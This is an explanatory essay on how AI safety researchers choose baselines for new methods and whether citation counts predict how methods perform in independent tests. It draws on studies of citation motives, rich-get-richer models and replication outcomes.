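# How AI safety researchers choose baselines, and whether citation counts predict performance

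## Baselines, citations and independent tests

A baseline is an existing method that researchers test alongside a new one to see whether the new one does better. Experimental work on AI safety relies heavily on these comparisons. A researcher might propose a way to stop an adversary from fooling an image classifier, or a way to detect inputs unlike anything a model has seen. The new method's score means little without an older method's score for comparison. Researchers often choose well-known methods as baselines. The usual measure of how well known a method is is its citation count, which is the number of later papers that cite the paper describing it, for whatever reason.

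Researchers can check whether highly cited methods work well when people other than a method's authors have tested it. This matters for safety research because if a field uses famous but mediocre methods as baselines, new methods will look better than they are, and researchers will overlook good methods that few people know.

### How a baseline gets into a paper

Suppose a small team has a classifier that sorts photographs of animals. All of its classes are animals, so it will label a photograph of a car as some animal, sometimes with high confidence. The team builds a detector to flag such photographs. The detector gives each photograph a suspicion score, and the team wants to show that these scores separate cars from animals better than those of existing detectors.

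*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) provides an obvious baseline, which takes the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class and treats a low value as a warning sign. The method needs almost no compute, and the paper expressly offers it as something for others to surpass. The team adds two more recent detectors, runs these three baselines and its own detector on the same photographs, and prints a table with its own detector in bold. The introduction to the team's paper cites a survey and the papers that first raised the problem, the methods section cites the network design and the photograph collection, and the experiments section cites the three baselines.

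Baselines usually make up a small part of a reference list. For *Why Did You Not Compare With That?* (Bedi, Pandey and colleagues, 2022), two annotators marked the baselines among the references of 2,075 computational linguistics papers. They found 4,989 baselines among about 56,000 references, roughly one in eleven. Papers from 2011 to 2015 averaged 31 references and 2.6 baselines. Some baselines don't appear in any citation count, because authors often give no reference for a standard technique or for a trivial rule such as always guessing the most common class.

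The team could make its detector look better than it is at almost every step, intentionally or not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control, and a mediocre method looks strong next to a weak one. Often the missing baseline is a simple one. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals that had presented new deep learning methods, and used a language model to construct simple baselines for each. In 12 of the 36 studies, the median simple baseline matched or beat the published model. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports win rates of 33.3% to 100% for new methods of selecting the informative columns of a dataset, with generally higher rates in studies that used fewer datasets and compared fewer methods.

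Uneven tuning can also favour a team's own detector. Most detectors have adjustable settings, and the team may spend weeks tuning its own while running the baselines with their default settings. For this reason, *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, asks researchers to detail how they trained and optimised their baselines. Bugs bias the comparison in the same direction. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, observed that researchers tend to accept a poor result from a competing method, but would search persistently for a programming error if their own method did as badly.

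The team will probably also have tried several versions of its detector. Suppose it tried eight, all exactly as good as the best baseline, and that chance shifts each version's measured score independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the eight will then score about 1.4 points above the baseline on average, enough to appear in bold as the top result in a table, even though nobody cheated. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) describes this as overfitting a method to a study design. Researchers also do the reverse, choosing datasets and measures that suit their method.

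Boulesteix and her co-authors surveyed classification papers from 2010 to 2012. None of the 43 that introduced a new method concluded that it did worse than existing ones, while five of the 12 that only compared existing methods named no clear winner. Part of this difference must come from failures that nobody wrote up. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), on solving the equations of fluid flow, argues that because the field rewards novelty and positive results, a paper with weak baselines is, other things equal, more likely to reach a prestigious venue and collect many citations.

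### Why one paper cites another

A citation count adds together references that authors made for quite different purposes. Four of them matter most for judging a method.

| Reason | What the imagined team might write | What it implies about the cited method's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "Several groups have studied unfamiliar inputs." | Nothing |
| Use | "We train the classifier with their procedure." | The team found it workable |
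| Comparison | "Our detector scores two points higher than theirs." | The team ran it, and it lost here |
| Criticism | "Their detector fails on blurred photographs." | Evidence against it |

Each of these reasons for citing a paper adds one to its citation count. Scholars have made many longer lists of reasons. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017), for example, includes citing to defend a claim against attack and to acknowledge pioneers. Sorting real citations by reason is harder than listing the reasons, because authors do not always state their purpose, as *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) notes in its review of the research.

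Background citations are the most common kind wherever people have counted them. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) hand-labelled 1,969 citations in papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They labelled 1,021 as background, 365 as use and 344 as comparison or contrast. They did not label praise or criticism, partly because earlier studies had found open criticism rare.

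Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger and more recent sample. In *Citing Less Critically*, they used a language model to label about 130,000 citations in 2025 conference papers from the same field. Of these, 60% merely mentioned the cited work, 21% supported it and 19% contrasted with it. The contrasting group includes both baselines and contradicted findings, so the share for baselines alone must be smaller. Works in that group averaged 322 citations, compared with 670 for works that were merely mentioned. This seems to count against the idea that authors choose their most famous rivals for comparison, although the contrasted works were also newer and had had less time to accumulate citations.

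Citation counts can also overstate use. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how scientists take up foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt to their own tasks. Over the preceding five years, a citation-based count overestimated real adoption by 160%, equivalent to counting 260 papers for every 100 that had used or customised such a model.

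### What makes a method useful

"Useful" needs a measure, since a paper can help a field even if its method doesn't outperform others. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector, but they also set standard tasks and metrics for a problem that few people were then studying, and that contribution remains useful no matter how many later detectors outperform theirs. Other papers are cited for a dataset or for an insight into why models fail. Boulesteix and her co-authors also count simplicity, computing time and storage among the qualities that make a method worth having.

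Performance is still the best candidate for the main measure, because it shows prospective users whether a safety method detects unusual inputs or withstands attacks as claimed. The results in the authors' own table are a poor guide to performance, for the reasons above. In an independent test, people other than the authors evaluate a published method using a protocol the authors did not choose.

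Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much better new methods look when their own inventors test them. Suppose the inventors of method B compare it with an older method, A, and someone else later introduces method C, using A and B as baselines. C's inventors want C to win but have no stake in how A and B compare, so their results include an independent test of B against A. Buchka and colleagues collected such pairs among methods for cleaning up data from a chip that reads chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods beat the older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. In later papers by others, the same methods won 64.3% of the time. The newer methods did tend to be better, but much less consistently than their inventors' papers suggested. The sample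 is small and covers one narrow area of biology, and the comparisons overlap too much for the usual margins of error to apply.

Independent tests also have faults. When a paper introduces method C and compares it with older methods A and B, the inventors of C may have given A and B equally little attention, and Boulesteix and her co-authors warn that such papers can underestimate both. They call a study "neutral" only if its main purpose is the comparison, its authors are reasonably impartial, and it gives a rationale for its choice of criteria, methods and datasets. Even a neutral study's result depends on the data. The comparison studies in their survey used a median of only five datasets, and a method that does well in most tests may still do badly on a particular problem.

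### Attacks, anomalies and unfamiliar inputs

Adversarial robustness concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. For example, an attacker might alter the pixel values in a photograph of a cat until a classifier labels it "truck". A defence is a method meant to keep a model correct or safe when an adversary chooses the inputs. Defences are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly. If an attack fools it on 300 of those 900, its robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack also fools it on 200 of the remaining 600, the figure drops to 40%, though the model has not changed. Computing the exact value is generally intractable (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues,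 2020, *RobustBench*), so attacking the model gives only an upper bound, and a defence can look strong because its authors used weak attacks.

Anomaly detection means finding data points that do not fit the expected structure of a dataset. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) give the examples of a badly performed chemistry experiment, a disease with rare symptoms and the early signs of a failing machine. In the common unsupervised version, the detector receives unlabelled points and gives each one a score, with higher scores for more suspicious points.

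Plain accuracy is a bad way to judge those scores. If one point in a hundred is anomalous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore favour AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal points score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal point, the anomaly scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

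Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike those a trained model learned from. The imagined team's car among the animals is a standard case, and AUROC is again the usual measure. The detector is generally added to a classifier, and it has to flag the car without making the classifier worse at sorting cats from dogs. OOD detection overlaps with neighbouring problems, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) brings five related problems, including anomaly detection, into one framework. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, point out that OOD detection and "open-set recognition" pursue essentially the same goal, yet researchers in each branch compare methods among themselves, on different benchmarks. A standard baseline in one branch can therefore go untested in the other.

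These fields are well suited to testing whether citations predict performance because outsiders have already rerun many of their published methods under common conditions. RobustBench covers more than 120 models and OpenOOD about 40 methods, while Bouman and colleagues ran 32 anomaly detection algorithms on 52 datasets. The results reported in the original papers could not be used for the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of over 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent choice of datasets.

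The shared tests RobustBench and OpenOOD draw mainly on papers from leading venues, so their methods are not a random sample and include few that are rarely cited. The tests are also not always fully independent, because Yixuan Li, who helped build OpenOOD, also co-authored MOS, one of the detectors it ranks.

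## Three views of what a citation count tells you

Suppose a researcher needs a baseline and knows only that one detector has 3,000 citations and another has 40. Some people would expect the more cited detector to work better, because they consider citations an imperfect but usable guide to quality. Others would suspect that its paper was more interesting or better presented. Still others would guess that the method came first, was simple and had code, so researchers got into the habit of comparing with it. All three explanations can be partly true of the same method, but they lead to different expectations about how it will do in an independent test.

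### Citations as a good enough guide

Supporters of citation counts argue that nobody can read the work of thousands of researchers closely enough to rank them, and that no other measure captures influence better across so many people. Machine learning researchers already use citations as their yardstick, and the field has still advanced quickly. Citations also show whose work other researchers use, so a highly cited researcher probably understands what the community uses.

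Supporters also point to how unevenly citations are distributed. Among 5,155 papers from twelve leading conferences on machine learning, vision, language and robotics in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8%, according to data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Luck may explain some of this, so supporters check whether researchers who are highly cited early are also highly cited later. Among researchers who published their first lead-author paper at one of these conferences in 2015, citations to their 2016–2017 papers correlated at 0.55 with citations to their 2018–2020 papers, on a logarithmic scale. Earlier citations accounted for about 30% of the variation in later ones (0.55 squared).

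The same correlation could appear if early success simply led to more success. This is called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. A student with one lucky paper may get a job at a top institution, which brings better students, more funding, more computing power and more readers. Supporters of citation counts accept this, and advise judging researchers' output against the resources they had. They also accept that influence differs from value, and that researchers often chase what is interesting over what is useful. Their claim is mainly about people, so using citations to choose a method requires a further assumption, that researchers tend to adopt methods that work.

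Raw citation counts include casual citations, a known weakness that Semantic Scholar tries to address by counting "highly influential" citations separately. The approach goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). They labelled 465 citations in computational linguistics papers and judged only 14.6% important, meaning that the new work used or extended the cited one. They then trained a classifier on clues such as how often a paper mentions the cited work and in which sections. When the classifier caught 90% of the important citations, about 65% of the citations it flagged were important.

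The filtered count is a much better sign of use than the raw one. But Valenzuela and colleagues class comparisons as incidental, so their filter is meant to discard citations a method receives for serving as a baseline. That removes much of the effect of habit, but also citations from people who ran the method against a rival.

The broadest evidence that citations track quality comes from British universities. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citations with expert scores for 87,739 journal articles, which panels had rated for originality, significance and rigour in a national assessment. After adjusting each article's citations for its field and year, the study found a positive rank correlation between citations and scores in all 34 fields. Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, on a scale from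 -1 to 1. The values ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, and the higher ones were mostly in medicine, physics, chemistry and biology.

If citation counts and quality both followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5, the more cited of two random articles would be the better one about two times in three. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be better about 53% of the time, barely above chance. Very high counts didn't guarantee quality either. In every field, at least one of the 25 most cited articles missed the top score.

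Some of this agreement may come from the scoring itself, because "significance" overlaps with influence and 11 of the 34 panels could consult citation data when their assessors disagreed. Thelwall and colleagues also note that citations best reflect scientific impact and may undervalue rigour. Rigour is closer than impact to what an independent test of a safety method measures.

Expert judgement, the obvious alternative, is noisy. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they estimate that half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. The scores of the 414 accepted papers had almost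 no correlation (0.051) with their citations seven years later. For rejected papers, many of which later appeared elsewhere, *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives a correlation of 0.22. It attributes the lower correlation for accepted papers to the removal of weak papers, which leaves scores that differ too little to predict much.

Language models now offer another way to assess papers at scale. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) found that ChatGPT could give reasonable quality estimates in most areas of science, even for articles too new to have citations. According to *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), earlier studies suggest that such scores correlate positively with human assessments in every field.

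*A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's research scores work best when ChatGPT is given only the title and abstract, and concludes that it is guessing at a score without really evaluating the research. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) reports that in several biomedical and technical subjects, articles with more complex abstracts got higher ChatGPT scores but did not generally get more citations.

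### Citations as a reward for interest and presentation

Sceptics doubt that researchers cite what works. Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers cite papers that help them make their own case.
2. Striking results help more than dull ones.
3. Striking results are less likely to be true.
4. Readers can't tell from a paper whether its result will hold up, and few of them test it before citing it.
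5. Later failures do little to reduce a paper's citations.

If all five are correct, a high citation count is weak evidence that a method works, and might even count against it.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* makes the case for the first two premises. It argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers that their own work is sound, and that strong, statistically significant results do this best. It adds that Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, saw citations as a sign of a source's usefulness, not its quality.

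The claim that striking results are less reliable follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, and 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass. If half of the ideas are good, 400 good ideas and 25 bad ones pass, so 94% of the ideas that pass are good. If only one in ten is good, 80 good ideas and 45 bad ones pass, and the share falls to 64%. Surprising results resemble the second case because readers thought them unlikely beforehand.

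Direct evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* examined findings that other teams had tried to replicate with new data. Findings that raters considered more surprising replicated less often, but the statistical test was inconclusive about whether the two were related.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts in natural language processing could tell which of two competing research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks by reading descriptions of them. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, on topics they knew. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Even using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised accuracy to just 60%. The experts often preferred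 mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

Unlike those experts, readers of a published paper see results, but the results may be selective. Authors sometimes report scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and leave out the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Reviewers sometimes miss such omissions. Supporters of citation counts concede that researchers are most drawn to interesting work where a field lacks concrete measures of success, and that the resulting fads can last for years.

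The evidence on failed replications is mixed. *Pandora's Box* summarises a study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, who found that papers that failed to replicate had drawn more citations than those that replicated. But in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate was associated with an average citation decline of 14%. That is some correction, but a paper that would otherwise have received 100 more citations would still receive 86.

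Most of this evidence comes from psychology and the life sciences, where checking a result can mean recruiting new participants or repeating laboratory work. Checking a machine learning method may only mean downloading code, and anyone who uses the method as a baseline has to run it. The claim that few citers test what they cite is therefore less certain for methods with public code, though it still applies to the many researchers who mention a method without running it.

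### Citations as a record of convenience and custom

A method could also become famous without being especially good or interesting. In 1965 the physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price observed that a few papers collect a very large share of citations, and he later proposed a mechanism that doesn't depend on quality. In his model, each new paper cites a certain number of older ones, and an older paper's chance of being cited is proportional to its existing citations plus a constant. With a constant of 1, three papers with 9, 4 and 0 citations have weights of 10, 5 and 1, so the first has a 62.5% chance of getting the next citation and the last about 6%.

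Newman worked out what this implies for the earliest papers in a field in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008). Let *t* be a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest. The model predicts an average of *r*(*t*^(-1/(α-1)) - 1) citations for that paper, where *r* is the constant and α describes how unevenly citations are spread. Newman fitted the model to 2,407 papers on the theory of networks and obtained *r* = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With those values, a paper one twentieth of the way through should have about 60 citations, and a paper halfway through should have fewer than 5.

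The real counts showed a similar pattern. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations, the next 10% averaged 26, and the most recent 10% averaged 0.08. The first two groups appeared only a little apart, so age alone can't explain the gap between them. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) looked at a narrower topic, "scale-free" networks, in which a few points have very many links. The paper that started the topic had nearly ten times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers predicted.

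Newman's common-sense explanation is that authors have to cite something, and at first there is little else to cite. The pressure is greater for baselines, because anyone proposing a new detector needs scores to compare with. The easiest scores to get come from a method that runs quickly, takes few lines of code and was used in earlier papers. If 200 later papers report detectors that beat Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, it gains 200 citations. A better method that is slow and has no public code may gain none. Convenience may even be a good reason to choose a baseline, since a shared reference point makes papers easier to compare, but the citation count then measures how often people needed one.

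The model doesn't fit everywhere. Newman found no first-mover advantage among papers on adult neural stem cells, apparently because they belonged to a larger existing field. Even in network theory, many later papers received many more citations than the model predicts, which Newman took as a hopeful sign that content matters. He suggested comparing each paper only with others from about the same date. By that measure, a 2006 paper with 63 citations scored slightly higher than the most cited paper in the network data, which had 2,623 citations (7.2 versus 7.1 standard deviations above the average for their dates).

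### AI systems that learn from citations

Researchers have begun training AI systems to judge papers by their citations, so any bias in the counts can pass into the tools that help decide what to study next. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and treats citations as the research community's judgment of impact.

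Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from a preprint archive, matching the two papers in each pair by subfield and approximate date. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count, so 30 against 20 would qualify but 100 against 80 would not. They trained a language model, which they call Scientific Judge, to read both titles and abstracts, reason in writing and pick the more cited paper, rewarding it for each correct choice.

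They tested it on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, showing each pair in both orders and giving credit only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of the larger of their two main models from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong general model from OpenAI. On papers from 2025, after the training period, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores, reaching 88.5%, although these pairs came only from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings. The model still improved, though by less, when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, so it hadn't just learned to recognise prestigious groups.

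Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every pair, and ideas that won more comparisons earned more reward. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation.

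None of these tests shows whether the method in the preferred paper works better. In one published example, the judge correctly favours an optimisation algorithm over a way of generating training data, partly on the grounds that such algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but not better performance. Matching papers by date removes most of the advantage of being published first, but a model can still learn which topics are fashionable and which abstracts appeal to readers.

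Other groups train models on performance. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, each labelled by which idea had won on more benchmarks. With a tool for retrieving related papers, the model reached 77% accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs that experts found hard, it scored 64.4%, getting seven more right than the experts did. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Their small fine-tuned model reached 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Mule and colleagues regard novelty and excitement as only proxies, since a novel and well-argued idea can still fail. Performance labels have a weakness too. Wen and colleagues took theirs from the results tables of published papers, where a method's inventors often ran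 the comparison.

Language models can also change citation counts directly, by choosing references for authors. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors and no citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten papers from a set. The most cited tenth of the pool received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice, and models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Eight human experts showed no shared preference, though one of them made most of the selections. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned an existing consensus or have similar criteria for what makes a paper look citable. Liu and colleagues also found that language models favour popular papers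 when choosing citations, but caution that this bias may be specific to the conferences they studied.

### Questions that evidence can answer

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions, and the answers should differ according to what drives citations.

| Question | If citations track quality | If they reward interest and presentation | If they record convenience and custom |
|---|---|---|---|
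| Do results that hold up attract more citations? | Yes | No, perhaps fewer | About the same number |
| Do highly cited methods rank higher in independent tests? | Yes | No, perhaps lower | Not among methods of the same age and ease of use |
| What happens to a method's citations after it fails a public test? | They fall sharply | They fall slightly | They continue while it remains a standard baseline |
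| Why do authors choose a baseline? | It performs well | It is prominent | Earlier papers used it, and it is easy to run |
| Do equally good methods gain citations from having code? | Slightly | Slightly | Substantially |

Differences in age can distort the relationship between citations and performance. Suppose three detectors from 2017, 2020 and 2023 have AUROCs of 80%, 85% and 90%, and 3,000, 800 and 100 citations. The rank correlation between citations and performance is then -1, but this might only be because the field improved and older papers had longer to collect citations. Among detectors published in the same year, the more cited ones could still perform better.

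## Whether results that hold up are cited more

The most direct evidence comes from psychology and economics, where large projects have repeated published experiments with new participants. These replications check whether an effect appears again, while an independent test of a method checks how well it performs next to its rivals. A detector could produce exactly the scores its paper reported and still be mediocre. Comparing citations with the performance of methods still raises the same statistical problems as comparing them with replication results, and two studies of replications reached opposite conclusions from largely the same data.

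### The gap between failed and successful replications

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) drew on three projects, which respectively repeated 100 psychology experiments, 18 economics experiments, and 21 social science experiments from the journals Nature and Science. A result counted as replicated if the repeat found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or lower. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) By that standard, 39% of the psychology results, 61% of the economics results, and 62% of the Nature and Science results replicated.

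Serra-Garcia and Gneezy analysed 80 studies whose replication outcomes experts had bet on in a prediction market, and took citation counts from Google Scholar. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That is a large gap, since a recent paper in Nature or Science was then getting around 40 citations a year on average, and one in the three psychology journals between three and six. The experts predicted fairly reliably which papers would replicate, and the papers they expected to fail also had more citations.

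Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that weaker results attract more attention because reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting. They couldn't test this, but an example shows how selection could produce such a pattern. Suppose a journal receives 400 papers, 100 for each combination of interesting or dull and solid or shaky, and rejects only those that are both dull and shaky. Half of the 200 interesting papers it publishes are solid, compared with all of the 100 dull ones. Interest and solidity were unrelated among the submissions, but among the published papers the interesting ones are less likely to be solid. A machine learning conference that accepts methods for either a striking idea or a high score would create the same pattern among published methods.

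After the replications appeared, the gap narrowed by about one citation a year, which is within the margin of error. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read later citations of 34 papers that had failed to replicate. Only 12% of those citations acknowledged the failure (15% for Nature and Science, 9% for economics and 12% for psychology). The gap existed before the replications, so citations that mention the failures can't have created it. Papers that cited the failed results received 25.6 citations themselves on average, about as many as the 23.7 for papers that cited the successful ones.

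Some of this evidence divides replications crudely into successes and failures. The projects usually repeated only one of several results in a paper, and a single p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove the original finding false. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a finer measure, the size of the repeated effect relative to the original. A full-sized effect was associated with 85 fewer citations than no effect, but the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold.

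### The dispute over the model

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reexamined the same three projects and disagreed with Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. The first discrepancy was that the data contained 139 papers, and Raff couldn't work out how they had arrived at 80. According to their methods section, only 41 of the 100 psychology replications had a prediction market. Adding the 18 and 21 papers from the other two projects gives 80, while including all 100 psychology replications gives 139.

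The choice matters because psychology makes up about half of the smaller set and 72% of the larger one, and the psychology replications show no significant citation gap on their own. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge this, but report that their overall conclusion still holds when they include all 96 psychology replications whose originals had found a significant effect.

Raff's main objection is to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that assumes their variance equals their mean. In these data the mean is 438 citations and the variance is 504,639. If the assumption held, the standard deviation would be about 21 instead of about 710, and some 95% of papers would have between 397 and 479 citations. Assuming so little scatter makes ordinary differences between papers look like strong evidence, so a gap can test as significant when a few very famous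 papers happened to fall on one side.

The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, which lets the variance exceed the mean. If μ is the mean, the variance is μ + μ²/φ, so a smaller φ gives a larger variance. A φ of about 0.38 matches the mean and variance here.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had already partly addressed this problem by using "robust" standard errors for total citations. These estimate uncertainty from the actual scatter in the data, so the poor Poisson fit doesn't by itself invalidate their result. But robust standard errors are less reliable in small samples with a few extreme values, and this sample has only 80 papers, with very uneven citation counts.

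Raff then reran the comparison in six ways, varying the model, the source of the citation counts and the fields included. The table converts the coefficients from a logarithmic scale into the citations that replicated papers received relative to papers that failed to replicate.

| Data | Poisson model | Negative binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar, original three projects | 1.7% more (p = 0.129) | 1.7% more (p = 0.150) |
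| Semantic Scholar, original three projects | 12% more (p < 0.001) | 86 times as many (p < 0.001) |
| Semantic Scholar, with medicine added | 78% more (p < 0.001) | 78% more (p = 0.004) |

None of the six analyses found that papers whose results failed to hold up were cited more. But the findings range from no clear relationship to a strong positive one, even though the yearly counts from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar correlate closely. The figure of 86 times is not believable. It is probably a failed fit or a misprint, since the two models agree in the other rows.

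Raff attributes the instability to pooling fields with different citation rates. As a rough illustration, suppose every Nature or Science paper gets 40 citations a year and every psychology paper gets 5, whether or not it replicates. Thirteen of the 21 Nature and Science results replicated, as did 39 of the 100 psychology results. The 52 replicated papers would then average 13.8 citations a year and the 69 failed ones 9.1, a gap of about 50% caused only by pooling the two groups.

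Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's model used a separate average for each project, which removes this distortion. The criticism therefore applies more to Raff's six reruns than to the original study.

Raff's own solution is a hierarchical model that estimates a separate relationship between replication and citations for each field. It assumes that these relationships are similar, so the estimate for a field with few papers draws partly on data from the other fields. It also predicts citations for each of a paper's first ten years and allows for papers that nobody cites at first. With this model, Raff found no relationship in psychology, economics or the social science experiments, regardless of the source of the citation counts. In medicine, papers that replicated had higher citation rates.

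The hierarchical model explained 41% of the variation in the Google Scholar data, while the best of the simple negative binomial models explained 0.4%. Part of that improvement must come from letting each field have its own citation rate. The better fit makes the model more credible, but it is little evidence of how much replication matters.

It seems safer to conclude that these three projects show no clear relationship between whether a result holds up and how often it is cited. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated the largest citation gap for papers in Nature and Science, but only eight of those papers failed to replicate, so a few famous ones could account for much of the gap.

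### The machine learning sample

Raff's result for machine learning looks more encouraging for citation counts. Papers that Raff reproduced received citations at a higher rate than papers Raff tried and failed to reproduce. Papers with public code also received citations at a higher rate than those without. Reproducible papers were also more likely to have a citation rate that kept multiplying for years.

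However, the sample is unusual. Raff chose many of the papers out of personal interest and judged their reproducibility from personal attempts, so kept them out of the hierarchical model. A specialist might have reproduced some of the papers that Raff could not. Raff withheld the titles of these nearly 100 papers, partly because readers might take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible".

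Citations could also be partly a cause of reproducibility. A well-known method is more likely to have tutorials, discussions and descriptions in later papers, which make it easier to rebuild.

Raff found that machine learning papers with more tables had higher citation rates, and suggests that tables may make it easier for later authors to reuse the reported results. A researcher looking for baseline numbers could cite such a paper without running its method.

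### Larger collections of replications

Dougherty and Horne, in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, analyzed 190 replication attempts from eight collections, mostly in psychology, of which 80 (42.1%) had succeeded. After controlling for the journal's impact factor, the number of authors, the year and the area of psychology, they found the data about 13 times more likely if citations were unrelated to replication than under their alternative hypothesis.

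Their estimate is still compatible with anything from no relationship to one that would make citations a slightly useful guide to replication. A paper with about 2.7 times as many citations had an estimated 1.27 times the odds of replicating, with a plausible range from 0.99 to 1.63. Dougherty and Horne also used an automated tool to check 45,144 articles for statistical reporting errors, and found practically no connection between citations and the error rate.

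Clark and colleagues review four earlier studies of replication and citations, including Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's, and describe their results as mixed overall. Two of the studies looked at the big psychology replication project and found that papers were cited slightly more after a successful replication and slightly less after a failed one, but neither difference was statistically significant.

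Clark and colleagues found a 14% decline in citations after a failed replication, which seems to contradict the unchanged gap that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found, but the two studies had different designs. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared a few dozen papers that failed to replicate with a few dozen that succeeded, while Clark and colleagues compared failed papers with those same papers' earlier citation trends. The decline also grew with time, so studies that follow papers for only a year or two would tend to miss it.

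Papers don't fail to replicate at random, and other criticism of the same findings could have contributed to the decline. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), a conference talk whose co-authors include Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler, addresses this by comparing papers that failed to replicate with matched controls, using a library of over 1,000 replications. The analysis was still preliminary in May 2026.

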